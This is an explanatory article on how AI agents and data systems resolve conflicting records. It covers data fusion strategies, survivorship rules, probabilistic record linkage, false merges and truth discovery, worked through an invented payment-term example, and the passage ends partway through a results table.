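# How AI agents should weigh provenance against completeness when records conflict

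## Conflicting records and the signals that could settle them

Records conflict when they describe the same thing but give different values for the same field. This happens wherever an organisation keeps one fact in several places, and it is now a practical problem for AI agents. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as database queries, searches and file reads, over several steps. It gathers records from systems that different people built and maintain, and it usually has to return a single answer.

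Copying records between systems can create conflicts. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) test agents on a fictional company whose simulated software includes two customer databases, Salesforce and HubSpot. Salesforce holds 2,500 of the company's sales deals, and HubSpot holds copies of 2,464 of them. Some of the copies differ from the Salesforce deal in amount or closing date, so an agent that queries both systems can get two different amounts or dates for the same deal.

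Conflicts also arise when a correction reaches only some of the places that hold the old value. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that corrects a figure in chat and email and then in a revised data sheet, while its older notes keep the original. The benchmark's simulated workplace keeps every superseded version among its 7,140 records. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the ten models tested, correctly answered 36.3% of the questions about conflicts between sources with ten retrieved records, and 55.2% with fifty.

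### A running example

In an invented case, a supplier sells parts to a business customer. Someone in the supplier's finance team asks an agent for the payment term, the number of days the customer has to pay an invoice. The agent finds four records.

| Record | Payment term | Fields filled | Date on the record | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | 60 days | 4 of 10 | 2024 | Agreed and signed by both parties |
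| Customer database | 30 days | 10 of 10 | Last night, from a batch job | Unknown |
| Help-desk system | 30 days | As in the database | As in the database | Copy of the database |
| Reporting system | 30 days | As in the database | As in the database | Copy of the database |

The ten fields are the ones the database keeps for every customer, and the contract happens to supply four of them. Completeness, recency and majority all favour 30 days, but provenance favours 60 because two parties signed the contract, while the database doesn't show who entered 30 or on what basis.

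### Contradictions and their lookalikes

Many records that appear to conflict turn out not to. Bleiholder and Naumann (2006), in *Conflict Handling Strategies in an Integrated Information System*, use "contradiction" only for two or more different values, none of them blank, that describe the same property of the same object. When one record has a value and another has a blank, they call it an "uncertainty", or gap. One field can show both, as in a small table of researchers' employers in Dong and Naumann (2009), *Data Fusion*. Of the five sources it lists for the computer scientist Michael Stonebraker, three give MIT, one gives Berkeley and one is blank. If the contract in the example had no payment term, the agent would face a gap, because no other value would contradict the 30 in the database.

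Differences in format can also look like conflicts. In *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) show the same book number written as "ISBN 9780547928227" by one source and "978-0547928227" by another. Removing the prefix and hyphen makes them identical. Differences in detail can look like conflicts too. A conflict-classification prompt reprinted in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) counts variations in detail or granularity as no conflict, so "60 days" and "60 days from the invoice date" would normally pass as the same answer.

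Some fields have several true values. Kucuk and colleagues give the example of a novel's genre, which one bookseller lists as fantasy and another as fantasy and adventure. The right result is a set, and a program that keeps only one value discards correct data. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan and colleagues (2025) sorted disagreements among web search results and called such answers complementary, meaning that one person could reasonably accept all of them. A payment term has only one true value, at least in a contract with a single term for all invoices, because the same bill cannot be due in both 30 and 60 days.

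Change over time is harder to rule out. Cattan and colleagues give the example of how many countries recognise same-sex marriage, where an old page and a new page can each have been right when written. The user may even want the old value, as in Lee and colleagues' questions about what a deadline was at 14:00, before a later revision. In the running example, after signing, the supplier and the customer might have agreed to change the payment term to 30 days. The stamp in the database cannot confirm this, because it shows when a batch job wrote the record, and the job may have had nothing to do with the payment term. The agent cannot tell an error from an update until it finds an amendment or good reason to believe there is none.

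### What each signal measures

A value's provenance is who or what produced it and the steps through which it reached the record. Groth and Moreau (2013) write in *PROV-Overview*, an introduction to the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, that people can use this information to judge how far to trust the data. However, a value with a well-documented history may still have started as a guess.

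Authority is a source's standing to settle the value of a particular field, which comes either from a rule or from observing the fact directly. An organisation that sets authority by rule names a system of record. The Washington State Office of Financial Management's glossary entry *System of Record (SOR)* defines the term strictly, allowing only one such system for any given piece of information. Authority applies to individual fields, so a contract may settle the payment term but not the customer's current telephone number. It also differs from provenance, since an organisation can designate a database as authoritative without knowing where many of its values came from.

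The *Data Quality Good Practice Guide* (Gregório and Duncan, 2026), written for the UK's National Physical Laboratory, follows the international standard ISO 25012 in defining accuracy as the degree to which data correctly represent the true value. It lists credibility separately, as the degree to which users regard the data as true. A typing error in the designated system is inaccurate, but it can still be credible if everyone in the company believes it.

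A record's completeness is the share of its fields that are filled. A UK government guide, *Meet the data quality dimensions* (2021), explicitly distinguishes completeness from accuracy, since a full data set may still contain incorrect values. The guide also ties completeness to how the data is used. A missing allergy in a patient's file is serious, while a missing email address may not affect care. By that standard, the contract's six blanks are not a defect for someone who only needs the payment term.

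Coverage is the share of all things, or of all true values, that a source reports. Dong and Naumann include both in "completeness", which they use for the number of records as well as the number of attributes. A source can have a high count of one and a low count of the other. For example, one database might hold full records for half the customers, while another holds only the name of every customer.

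Recency is how new a value appears to be, judged by its date. That date can be a valid time, when the value was true in the world, or a recorded time, when a system stored it. Last night's stamp is a recorded time, while the contract's date is closer to a valid time because it marks when the parties agreed on the term. Gregório and Duncan describe a related dimension, currentness, which is whether data are the right age for the purpose. They point out that real-time monitoring needs immediate data, while a historical analysis may use records that are decades old.

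### Ignoring, avoiding and resolving conflicts

Long before language models had tools, database researchers studied how to choose one value, or one set of values, from conflicting records of the same thing. They call this data fusion. Bleiholder and Naumann divide the strategies for it into three classes.

Strategies that *ignore* conflicts don't choose between values. "Pass it on" gives every value to the user or to another program, while "consider all possibilities" lists every combination of values across the fields. The name "ignore" is a little misleading, because an agent that passes on both 60 and 30 has told the user about the problem. Silent resolution does the opposite, since the agent picks one value and never mentions that there was another.

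Strategies that *avoid* conflicts apply a general policy without weighing each disagreement. "Take the information" prefers any value to a blank, which fills gaps but doesn't help with the payment term, where all four records have a value. "No gossiping" reports only what is consistent, so it would leave out the payment term. This is close to abstention, where an agent declines to pick a value because the evidence does not settle it. With "trust your friends", someone chooses a preferred source once, and the system takes that source's value whether or not the records conflict. Bleiholder and Naumann note that avoidance takes less computation than resolution but loses precision, since it leaves some of the available information unused.

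Strategies that *resolve* conflicts consider all the data, and any descriptive information such as dates, before settling on a value. "Cry with the wolves" takes the most common value, which is 30. "Keep up to date" takes the newest, also 30. "Roll the dice" picks at random, so it has a three-in-four chance of returning 30 if each of the four records counts as one entry. These three strategies choose among existing values, so a person can trace the result to a source. "Meet in the middle" may create a new value. Here it gives the mean of 60, 30, 30 and 30, which is 37.5 days and appears in none of the records.

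Bleiholder and Naumann list their "most complete" function as a way to carry out "trust your friends". The function selects the source with the fewest blanks in the field concerned. For payment terms, it measures how often a source fills in that field across all customers, which is closer to coverage than to the ten filled fields in one customer's record.

### Survivorship rules and the golden record

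Companies apply the same ideas when they merge duplicate customer records. Software first decides which records describe the same customer, a step called record linkage, and then reduces each group to one "golden record". *Optimizing Human Involvement for Entity Matching and Consolidation* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) divides the task into the same two steps. For the second, it mentions majority voting and truth discovery, which estimates the reliability of the sources together with the true values. Despite their name, golden records can be inaccurate. On three real datasets, the paper's method of scheduling questions to human reviewers raised the quality of golden records from 70% to 90%, which still left many wrong.

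A survivorship rule is the fixed rule that says which value is kept in the merge. Vendors offer a fairly short menu:

- **Source priority.** Salesforce's *Map and Unify Data* describes a "source sequence" that ranks trusted sources above less validated ones. Oracle's *Survivorship Rules* includes a rule under which the highest source confidence wins.
- **Most recent.** Salesforce and Oracle both offer this, and Oracle also has the reverse, "history wins", which keeps the value with the oldest update.
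- **Most complete.** Microsoft's *Remove duplicates in each table for data unification* makes "most filled" the default: the row with the most populated columns wins, and a tie goes to the row with the larger primary key, an identifier that has no bearing on quality.
- **Most frequent.** Salesforce can select the value that occurs most often across the linked records.

In the running example, the last three rules give 30 days, "History wins" gives 60, and the result of source priority depends on how the administrator ranked the sources. The products also allow finer control. Microsoft lets a company take the most recent email address from one row and the postal address with the most fields filled in from another, and Salesforce keeps the values that weren't selected.

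ServiceNow's *Reconciliation rules* describes how to set authority for each field in an inventory of a company's computers and other equipment. "Static" rules determine which sources may update a field and in what order of precedence. "Dynamic" rules select a value from across all sources, such as the largest or the most reported. When both kinds exist for the same field at the same level, the dynamic rule takes precedence. For the payment term, a static rule could allow only the contract archive to write the field, but a dynamic rule for the most reported value would override it and restore 30.

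*Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (Shaik, Sultana and Shaik, 2026) describes a pipeline for merging customer data when one company buys another and both keep their customer records in Salesforce. For each field, the merged "golden record" takes the most recently modified value that is not blank. If two values are equally recent, it takes the buyer's. The golden record also keeps the earliest creation date among the records being merged, and a cross-reference table links every source record to the golden record it was merged into.

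Suppose this pipeline merged the four records in the example as one group. None has a blank payment term, so the pipeline uses the term from the most recently modified record. The database was modified last night and the contract in 2024, so the golden record gives 30 days. The two copies may have the same modification date as the database, but they also give 30 days, so a tie would not change the result. If the contract is the oldest record in the group, the golden record will also have the contract's creation date alongside the database's payment term.

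Shaik and colleagues tested the pipeline on synthetic data, in scenarios of up to 383,973 source records, but their results provide little evidence about whether the surviving values are true. They measured how well the software matched duplicates, which planted defects its quality checks caught, and how closely an hourly updated database agreed with one rebuilt from scratch. The two databases agreed on more than 99.3% of field values, but both used the same survivorship rule, so they could agree on a false value. The quality checks caught nearly every defect that broke a format or a required link. They flagged only 17 of the 755 records with first and last names swapped, and those only because of a second defect.

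A survivorship rule sets in advance, for a whole column or table, how much a date, a count or a source's rank should matter. Dong and Naumann considered none of the strategies they listed perfect, because even accurate sources contain mistakes, true values change, and sources copy each other's errors. Unlike a merge program, an agent can open the contract, look for an amendment, and find out that two of the four records are copies. To use these options well, it has to know when to give weight to a record's origin, completeness, date or agreement with other records as evidence of the true value.

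## Deciding whether two records describe the same thing

An agent can weigh two records against each other only if they describe the same thing. Suppose the contract in the running example is with the customer's subsidiary, a separate company with almost the same name. The subsidiary pays in 60 days and the customer pays in 30, so every record is correct. The records appear to conflict only because someone matched the contract to the wrong company. An agent that trusted the contract because both parties signed it would report the wrong payment term for the customer.

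Data fusion methods often assume that the records have already been matched. In *Record fusion*, Heidari, Kushagra and colleagues (2020) trained a program to choose between conflicting values, and it reached an average precision of about 98% when it was given the source of each record. However, they assumed the records were already matched correctly, so this figure doesn't include matching errors.

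### The Fellegi-Sunter model

Fellegi and Sunter published the standard statistical model of record linkage in 1969. It compares two records field by field and scores each comparison using two probabilities, which *Privacy preserving linkage using multiple match-keys* defines for records about people:

- **m** is the probability that a field has the same value in two records of the same person. It is below 1 because people move house and clerks make typing errors.
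- **u** is the probability that a field has the same value in two records of different people. It is about 0.5 for sex and close to zero for a patient number.

Each field that agrees gives the pair an agreement weight of log2(m/u), and each field that disagrees gives it a disagreement weight of log2((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. A weight of 1 means the result is twice as likely for a matching pair as for a non-matching pair. The model adds up the weights of all the fields, which is valid only if the fields agree or disagree independently of each other, both among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs.

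Two thresholds then divide the totals. Pairs above the upper threshold are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a person reviews those in between. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that, for given rates of the two kinds of error, this rule sends the fewest pairs to human review. Choosing the thresholds involves judgement. In *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, a study of hospital records, researchers tried thresholds of 10, 20 and 30, looked at the extra links each one produced, and settled on 21.5.

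Here is an invented pair of records. The probabilities for postcode come from the same hospital study.

| Field | Record A | Record B | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Hartley | Hartley | 0.95 | 0.01 | log2(0.95/0.01) = 6.57 |
| Postcode | LS6 9ZZ | YO10 9ZZ | 0.68 | 0.00001 | log2(0.32/0.99999) = −1.64 |
| Birth date | Blank | 14 March 1988 | | | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **4.93** |

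The different postcodes count only slightly against a match, because two records of the same person have different postcodes 32% of the time. A shared postcode would have added 16.05, because records of different people rarely have the same one.

If the thresholds are 0 and 10, this pair goes to a human reviewer. The missing birth date could have settled this. The hospital study scores day, month and year separately. With its probabilities, agreement on all three adds 12.56, which brings the total to 17.49 and makes the pair a link. If all three disagree, the total falls to −6.68, and the pair is a non-link.

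A total weight of 4.93 means that this pattern is about 30 times as likely if the records belong to one person as if they belong to two. Converting that weight into the probability of a match also requires knowing how common matches are among the pairs compared. *Probabilistic record linkage* combines the two with Bayes' theorem. If one pair in 1,000 is a true match, the two Hartleys have only about a 3% chance of being the same person.

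### How blanks affect matching

Giving a blank field a weight of zero treats it as evidence neither for nor against a match. This is correct if blanks are equally common in matching and non-matching pairs.

Even then, a blank field removes a chance to score points. Two records that agree on surname, postcode and birth date score 35.18 in the example. Without a birth date, they can score at most 22.62. With only a surname, they can score at most 6.57, which is below the upper threshold even when both records belong to the same person. Sparse records are therefore linked less often, and people with full records are over-represented among the links. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* points out that the appropriate thresholds change with each pattern of missing fields.

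Missing values also tend to occur together. *Linkage, Evaluation and Analysis of National Electronic Healthcare Data* describes an attempt to link infection records to children's intensive care records, in which records without a National Health Service (NHS) number were more likely to lack a surname. This broke the assumption that fields are independent. A small group of mostly complete records dominated the calculation, and the weights did not settle after three rounds of estimation.

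Some matching software has the opposite problem and links sparse records too readily. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle. A third record contains only the name. Most matchers link it to both restaurants because it has no address or telephone number that could conflict with theirs. Under the Fellegi-Sunter model, the same record would score points only for its name and might fall short of the threshold for a link.

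Pavani and colleagues require more confidence to match two records that have fewer filled fields in common. On 193,750 music records, this raised purity, the extent to which each group of matched records describes only one thing, from 77.7% to 86.1%. However, the stricter threshold will also reject some true matches between sparse records.

### False merges

A false merge joins records that describe different things. If the two Hartleys are different people and a program merges their records, a rule that prefers any value to a blank will give Record A the birth date from Record B. The merged record looks better than Record A because all three fields are filled, but it combines one person's postcode with another's birth date, and nothing in it shows the error.

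The same thing can happen within a single field. *ERBlox* (2016) describes a merge function that combines "250 Hamilton Str., K2J5G3" with "Hamilton Str., Peterbook" to produce "250 Hamilton Str., Peterbook, K2J5G3". The merged address is more complete than either original, but it doesn't exist if the originals refer to Hamilton Streets in different towns.

Cleaning data before matching can also cause false merges. In an example from Sun and colleagues, "Harvard CS" means Computer Science in some records and Cognitive Science in others. A program that expands every "CS" to "Computer Science" before matching puts both departments in one group, and the resulting golden record is correct for neither.

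One wrong link can also join whole groups of records. Many programs match A to C whenever A matches B and B matches C. In the restaurant example, the record with only a name would then link the Portland restaurant to the Seattle one, even though no program had compared the two directly. Pavani and colleagues found that chaining links this way reduced F1 from 0.667 to 0.002 on a benchmark of five million records. F1 combines precision (the share of proposed matches that are correct) and recall (the share of true matches found).

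They then added a check before each merge, in which the program compares up to three representative records from each group and blocks the merge if any pair doesn't match. This restored F1 to 0.667 on the five million records. But on the music records F1 reached only 0.277, compared with 0.540 without chaining, because the underlying matcher made too many mistakes for the check to catch.

### How often linkage goes wrong

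Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015), in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, tested the rule that England's hospital statistics used to recognise returning patients. The rule required records to agree on sex and date of birth, and also on an NHS number, a postcode, or a postcode and a local hospital number. They applied it to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care, where a separate, carefully checked patient number showed which admissions belonged to the same child.

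The rule missed 4.1% of the true matches and wrongly linked 0.2% of the non-matches. As a result, it understated the readmission rate by 3.8%. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues expected more errors in the national hospital statistics, where data quality is lower.

The odds of a missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. They were 3.1 times as high for patients whose deprivation score was missing, usually because the postcode was blank. A comparison of readmission rates between ethnic groups could therefore be wrong even if the overall rate were nearly right.

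Missing NHS numbers also contributed to false matches, and were involved in 131 of the 176. The rule allowed a link between records with the same sex, date of birth and postcode unless their NHS numbers differed, so a missing number could not prevent a link.

Changing the rule mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. With the strictest postcode check, missed matches rose to 7.3% and false matches stayed at 0.2%. The most relaxed check reduced missed matches to 3.8% but raised false matches to 3.4%.

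Some other studies also find uneven linkage. *Data Linkage*, a systematic review, found lower linkage rates for minority groups in seven of the fourteen studies that examined ethnicity, and no difference in five. In South London, *An approach to linking education, social care and electronic health records* could not match 17.5% of young mental health patients to school absence records. Some of these patients may have attended independent schools, which the school data did not cover, so their missing matches would not be linkage errors.

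### Language models as matchers

Language models can match records well without special training. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested them on pairs of records from sanctions lists and similar public sources. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 99.0%, compared with 91.3% for the rule-based program that had been in use. The scores look higher than they might on other data because 76.9% of the pairs were true matches, so a program that always answered "match" would have scored 87.0%.

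Most of the rule-based program's errors were false matches. It gave a score of 0.98 to two men with the same name on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, although their identity numbers and fathers' names differed. The language models more often missed matches when a name appeared in two scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic, or when a small typing error made two dates differ by a day. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, missed a true match in 6.1% of all pairs and made a false match in 0.6%.

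In their standard prompt, Smith and colleagues told the models that missing data is not evidence of difference and that they should answer "match" unless they found a contradiction. That default is risky for an agent running its own searches. The benchmark's pairs had already passed a filter for shared names, identifiers and other features, and most were matches. An agent that searches for a common surname may find mostly strangers, and a record containing only that surname would not contradict any of them, so the agent would wrongly match it to those strangers.

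Fine-tuned models can also learn to rely too heavily on one field. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained matchers on several datasets, including one of films. Only 0.5% of the non-matching pairs in the film training data had the same title, compared with 28.7% in the test data, so a shared title was a much more reliable sign of a match in training than in testing. One type of matcher had a precision of 96.9% with a 0.6-billion-parameter model but only 76.4% with an 8-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the larger model relied more on the title. When they made same-title pairs about equally common in training and testing, the gap between the model sizes disappeared.

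The number of records already in a group also affects the decision. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models between one and sixteen verified records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to it. Some of the new records came from a different company with a similar name. Going from one verified record to sixteen raised Claude Sonnet 5's false match rate from 0.5% to 24.5% and Claude Haiku 5.5's from zero to 22.0%. The rates for six open-weight models rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points.

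The larger groups helped the models find true matches, and Sonnet 5's recall rose from 11% to 71%. But the open models became only slightly better at telling true matches from false ones, so most of the change came from answering "yes" more often. The effect disappeared on Czech and Bulgarian records, where a single record with a full address was usually enough to identify the company.

False merges made further false merges more likely. When Han and colleagues replaced one of four verified records with a record from the wrong company, Qwen2.5-32B accepted another record from that same wrong company 55.1% of the time, up from 30.8%. Auditing the groups afterwards did not improve F1. Setting a stricter threshold for "yes", using pairs with known answers, worked better. In five of the six open models, it raised recall to between 1.3 and 2.1 times that of a matcher that saw only the first record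 in each group, with no detectable loss of precision.

### What to keep after a match

Matching can go wrong even with good methods, so an agent needs to be able to revisit its decisions. It should keep the original records, because a merged record may lack the values that would reveal the mistake. *Schema Evolution in Interactive Programming Systems* (2024) notes that splitting an entity is awkward once a merge has discarded the information needed to undo it. If a program deletes the two Hartley records and keeps only the merged one, nobody can tell which original the birth date came from.

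The agent should also keep the match score and note which fields agreed, disagreed or were blank. A score of 22 based on a surname and a postcode is a different kind of evidence from the same score based on a dozen weak agreements. The agent should check the score against pairs with known answers, too. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, found only slight overconfidence in RoBERTa, an older language model they had fine-tuned for matching. Han and colleagues found much worse overconfidence in Qwen2.5-32B, which gave a probability of at least 0.9999 to 83% of its wrong decisions when judging groups of eight or more records.

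Finally, the merge should be reversible. *Concept-centric Software Development* (2023) recounts how the data-analysis company Palantir rebuilt its matching system in the mid-2010s and made "unresolution", the undoing of a merge, a critical requirement. An earlier design combined every property into a single "winner" and didn't preserve where each property came from. The later design kept the objects together in a "bag" and logged the events that had put them there.

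*HERITRACE* (2026) describes a data-editing system that saves a new snapshot at every merge and keeps the history of both records. In *Ask the Curator* (2026), a demonstration of the system, a curator correctly merges two records of one publication, then merges in a different publication by mistake. The curator restores the snapshot saved between the two merges, which undoes the mistake and keeps the correct merge.

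For the payment term, the agent doesn't have to merge the four records. It can check whether the contract and the database give the same company registration number. If the contract has no number, the match may depend on a name that a subsidiary could share, and the agent should tell the finance employee this before comparing 60 days with 30.

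## Estimating which sources are reliable

Suppose the agent has confirmed that all four records describe the same customer. A majority vote returns 30 days instead of the contract's 60, but it counts every source equally and assumes that none copied from another. Truth discovery instead weights each source by its estimated reliability, and some versions also check whether sources copied from each other.

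### How the loop works

Measuring a source's reliability normally requires knowing the true values, but those are in dispute. Truth discovery therefore works in a loop, where a source counts as reliable if it often gives true values, and a value counts as likely to be true if reliable sources give it.

The idea goes back to Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They estimated, without having the correct answers, how often individual observers made errors in patient records. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm alternates between estimating the answers from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those answers.

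*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) extended truth discovery to sources that copy from each other. Their later paper, *Data Fusion: Resolving Conflicts from Multiple Sources*, illustrates the problem with five sources that list where computer scientists work, of which only Source 1 is right about everyone.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
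|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS |
| DeWitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

A majority vote among only the first three sources, which are independent, finds the right employer for every researcher except Carey, for whom each source gives a different answer. On the other four researchers, Source 1 matches the majority four times, Source 2 three times and Source 3 twice. Source 1 therefore gets the most weight, and its answer for Carey, UCI, wins.

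A program usually starts by giving every source the same reliability. It picks the most likely value for each item, recalculates each source's reliability from those values, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

### Turning accuracy into votes

ACCU, an algorithm from the same line of work, gives each source a vote that depends on its accuracy, A, which is the probability that a value from the source is true. It also requires n, the number of false values the field could have, and assumes that when a source is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of them.

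A source then gives the true value with probability A and any particular false value with probability (1−A)/n. The ratio of these probabilities is how many times more likely the source is to give a value if it is true than if it is false. The source's vote is the logarithm of this ratio, **ln(nA/(1−A))**. If the sources are independent, a program can add their votes, as with match weights in record linkage.

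In the running example, assume there are ten possible false payment terms, the contract has an accuracy of 0.95, and the other three sources each have an accuracy of 0.7.

| Source | Payment term | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | 60 days | ln(10 × 0.95/0.05) = 5.25 |
| Customer database | 30 days | ln(10 × 0.7/0.3) = 3.15 |
| Help-desk system | 30 days | 3.15 |
| Reporting system | 30 days | 3.15 |

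The total is higher for 30 days (9.45) than for 60 days (5.25). To convert the totals into probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each total, then divides each result by the sum of the results for all eleven possible values. The results before division are about 12,700 for 30 days, 190 for 60 days, and 1 for each of the nine values that no source gives, since their totals are zero. The probability of 30 days is 12,700/(12,700 + 190 + 9), or about 0.98. Dong and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, while others use natural ones, but the probabilities are the same if the conversion uses the same base as the logarithms.

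The three weaker sources win so easily because three independent sources would rarely make the same mistake out of ten possible ones. If 30 were the only possible mistake, the contract's vote would be 2.94 and the other three would total 2.54, so 60 would win. With real payment terms, sources may make the same mistake more often than they would with ten equally likely mistakes. Companies tend to use a few standard terms, and if the software fills in 30 by default, several people could leave the same wrong value in place. A variant called PopAccu deals with this by estimating from the data how common each false value is.

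The formula does not include the number of fields a record fills in, so the contract's six blanks and the database's ten filled fields do not affect their votes. Some other methods do reward quantity. In HUB, a source's reliability is the sum of the votes for all its values, so a source can score higher just by giving more values, as Li, Dong and colleagues point out in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015). Others treat a source's omission of a value as evidence.

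The accuracies of 0.95 and 0.7 are assumptions. ACCU would estimate a source's accuracy as the average probability of all the values it gives, which requires more than one payment term. If all four sources started at 0.8 and this were the only field, ACCU would give 60 days a probability below 0.001 and rate the contract as the least reliable source. To arrive at 0.95 and 0.7, a program would have to compare the contracts and database records of many customers.

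### Finding and discounting copies

Copying can make one source's mistakes look like agreement among several sources. In the table of researchers, Source 4 copies Source 3, and Source 5 also copies Source 3 but introduces an error. When Sources 4 and 5 are included in the vote, the majority becomes wrong for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy.

Agreement alone doesn't prove copying, because accurate sources agree whenever they are both right. Shared mistakes are more revealing. Suppose two sources each have an accuracy of 0.7, there are ten possible false values, and a copier takes 80% of its values from the other source. The formulas in Dong and colleagues then give these probabilities for a single field:

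| The two sources give | If independent | If one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.490 | 0.658 | × 1.3 |
| The same false value | 0.009 | 0.242 | × 27 |
| Different values | 0.501 | 0.100 | × 0.2 |

One shared false value is stronger evidence of copying than ten shared true values, which together multiply the odds of copying by about 19. If the customer database and the help-desk system misspell a customer's street in the same way, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third source. To work out which source copied, the method compares the accuracy of the shared values with the accuracy of each source's other values. A source is more likely to be the copier if the two differ greatly.

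The program then counts the sources one at a time and weights each vote by the probability that the source did not copy from those already counted. With a copying probability of 0.8, the database gets a full vote and the help-desk system gets 0.2 of one. The reporting system could have copied from either, so it gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each full vote is worth 3.15, so the three together have 1.24 × 3.15 = 3.91. The contract still has 5.25, so 60 days is now the most probable value, with a probability of 190/(190 + 50 + 9), or about 0.76.

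This result depends on the help-desk and reporting systems being copies of the database. If the help-desk staff had confirmed 30 days with the customer themselves, their vote and the database's would total 6.30, which is more than the total for 60 days. If the agent has documentation showing that both systems copy every value from the database, it can use a copying probability of 1, which raises the probability of 60 days to about 0.85.

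Copies of an accurate source are harder to detect because the source has few errors to copy. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a general limit of copy detection. For two sources with an accuracy of 0.95, a shared true value multiplies the odds that one copied the other by only 1.04.

Copy detection is also circular, because it depends on knowing which shared values are false. In the running example, 30 starts with three of the four votes, so it looks true and the agreement on it doesn't suggest copying. Dong and colleagues look for copying from the first round to reduce the risk of accepting a copied error, but the risk can remain when the copies form a majority.

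In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) added simulated AI agents that all gave the same wrong answers to science questions. A method that checked for shared errors was right only about 46% of the time, because the wrong answers had become its estimate of the truth. Grouping the agents by their underlying language model kept accuracy at about 86%, as long as the simulated agents were labelled as sharing a model.

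### Results on real data

In 2011, Li, Dong and colleagues tested truth discovery on data from public websites. They collected data on 1,000 stocks from 55 sites every weekday in July, and on 1,200 flights from 38 sites every day in December. The sites gave more than one value for 70% of the items, although many differences came from ambiguous definitions. For example, some sites listed the take-off time as the departure time, while most listed the time the plane left the gate.

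The researchers set the truth labels for 200 stocks by majority vote among NASDAQ, Yahoo! Finance, Google Finance, MSN Money and Bloomberg, using only items for which at least three of the five gave a value. For 100 flights, they used the airlines' own websites. The stock labels are weaker evidence, because any error that most of the five sites shared would count as the truth. The five sites were also among the 55 being tested. An airline observes its own departures, so its website is a better authority on departure times.

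The table shows the share of values that matched these labels on one day. In the "measured" columns, the researchers gave each algorithm the sources' accuracies instead of letting it estimate them. For those columns, AccuCopy, which adds copy detection and an allowance for similar values to ACCU, also received a list of known copiers.

| Method | Stocks, estimated accuracy | Stocks, measured accuracy | Flights, estimated accuracy | Flights, measured accuracy |
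|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.908 | – | 0.864 | – |
| ACCU | 0.899 | 0.910 | 0.868 | 0.910 |
| ACCU by field, allowing for similar values and rounding | 0.930 | 0.948 | 0.833 | 0.952 |
| AccuCopy | 0.892 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.960 |

Estimating accuracy alone (ACCU) barely helped, doing slightly worse than a majority vote on stocks and slightly better on flights. Copy detection helped a lot on flights, where the two biggest groups of copying sites were right only 71% and 53% of the time. It made results worse on stocks because the algorithm treated numbers very close to the truth as false and took them as signs of copying.

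The measured accuracies came from the same labels used to score the results, so those columns show a best case. Even so, they suggest that poor reliability estimates caused much of the error, especially on flights.

Li, Dong and colleagues did almost as well as AccuCopy with a simpler approach, keeping one site from each known group of copiers and taking a majority vote. This raised the result from 0.864 to 0.927 on flights and from 0.908 to 0.923 on stocks. An agent that already knows which records are copies can make the same correction without running any algorithm.

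Most methods did best with about the top five sites for stocks and the top nine for flights, and adding the rest made the results worse.

In a broader comparison, Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, rewrote 12 algorithms in a common framework and tested them on five real data sets, covering books, flights, weather, city populations and biographies. A different algorithm came first on each data set. The winner beat majority voting by an average of 3.2 percentage points, but nobody could have identified it without some true values to check against.

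Their version of ACCU, which included copy detection, raised precision on flights from 82.1% to 91.1%. Without copy detection, precision was 79.2%. On weather data, the version with copy detection had a precision of 52.3%, compared with 63.1% for majority voting. Waguih and Berti-Équille concluded that none of the algorithms had a clear advantage over majority voting once they took the extra running time into account. Their labels covered less than 8% of the items in four of the five data sets, so small differences between algorithms may not be meaningful.

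The scoring method can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of algorithm does. In a test on online bookshops' author lists, Dong and colleagues found that majority voting was right for 71% of books and their best method for 89%. They counted a list as wrong if an author was missing, misspelled or out of order. Waguih and Berti-Équille reformatted the bookshop data and judged each claimed value as true or false, and found that majority voting had a precision of 98%.

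### Language models as judges of conflicting values

A language model can skip the loop. Kucuk and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, a list of sources with their values and asked it for the correct value or set of values. They compared the model's answers with those from majority voting and established algorithms, including LTM, which allows several true values, and DART, which estimates a source's reliability separately for each subject area. The table gives F1 scores.

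| Data | Majority vote | DART | LTM | GPT-4o-mini, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Movies | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
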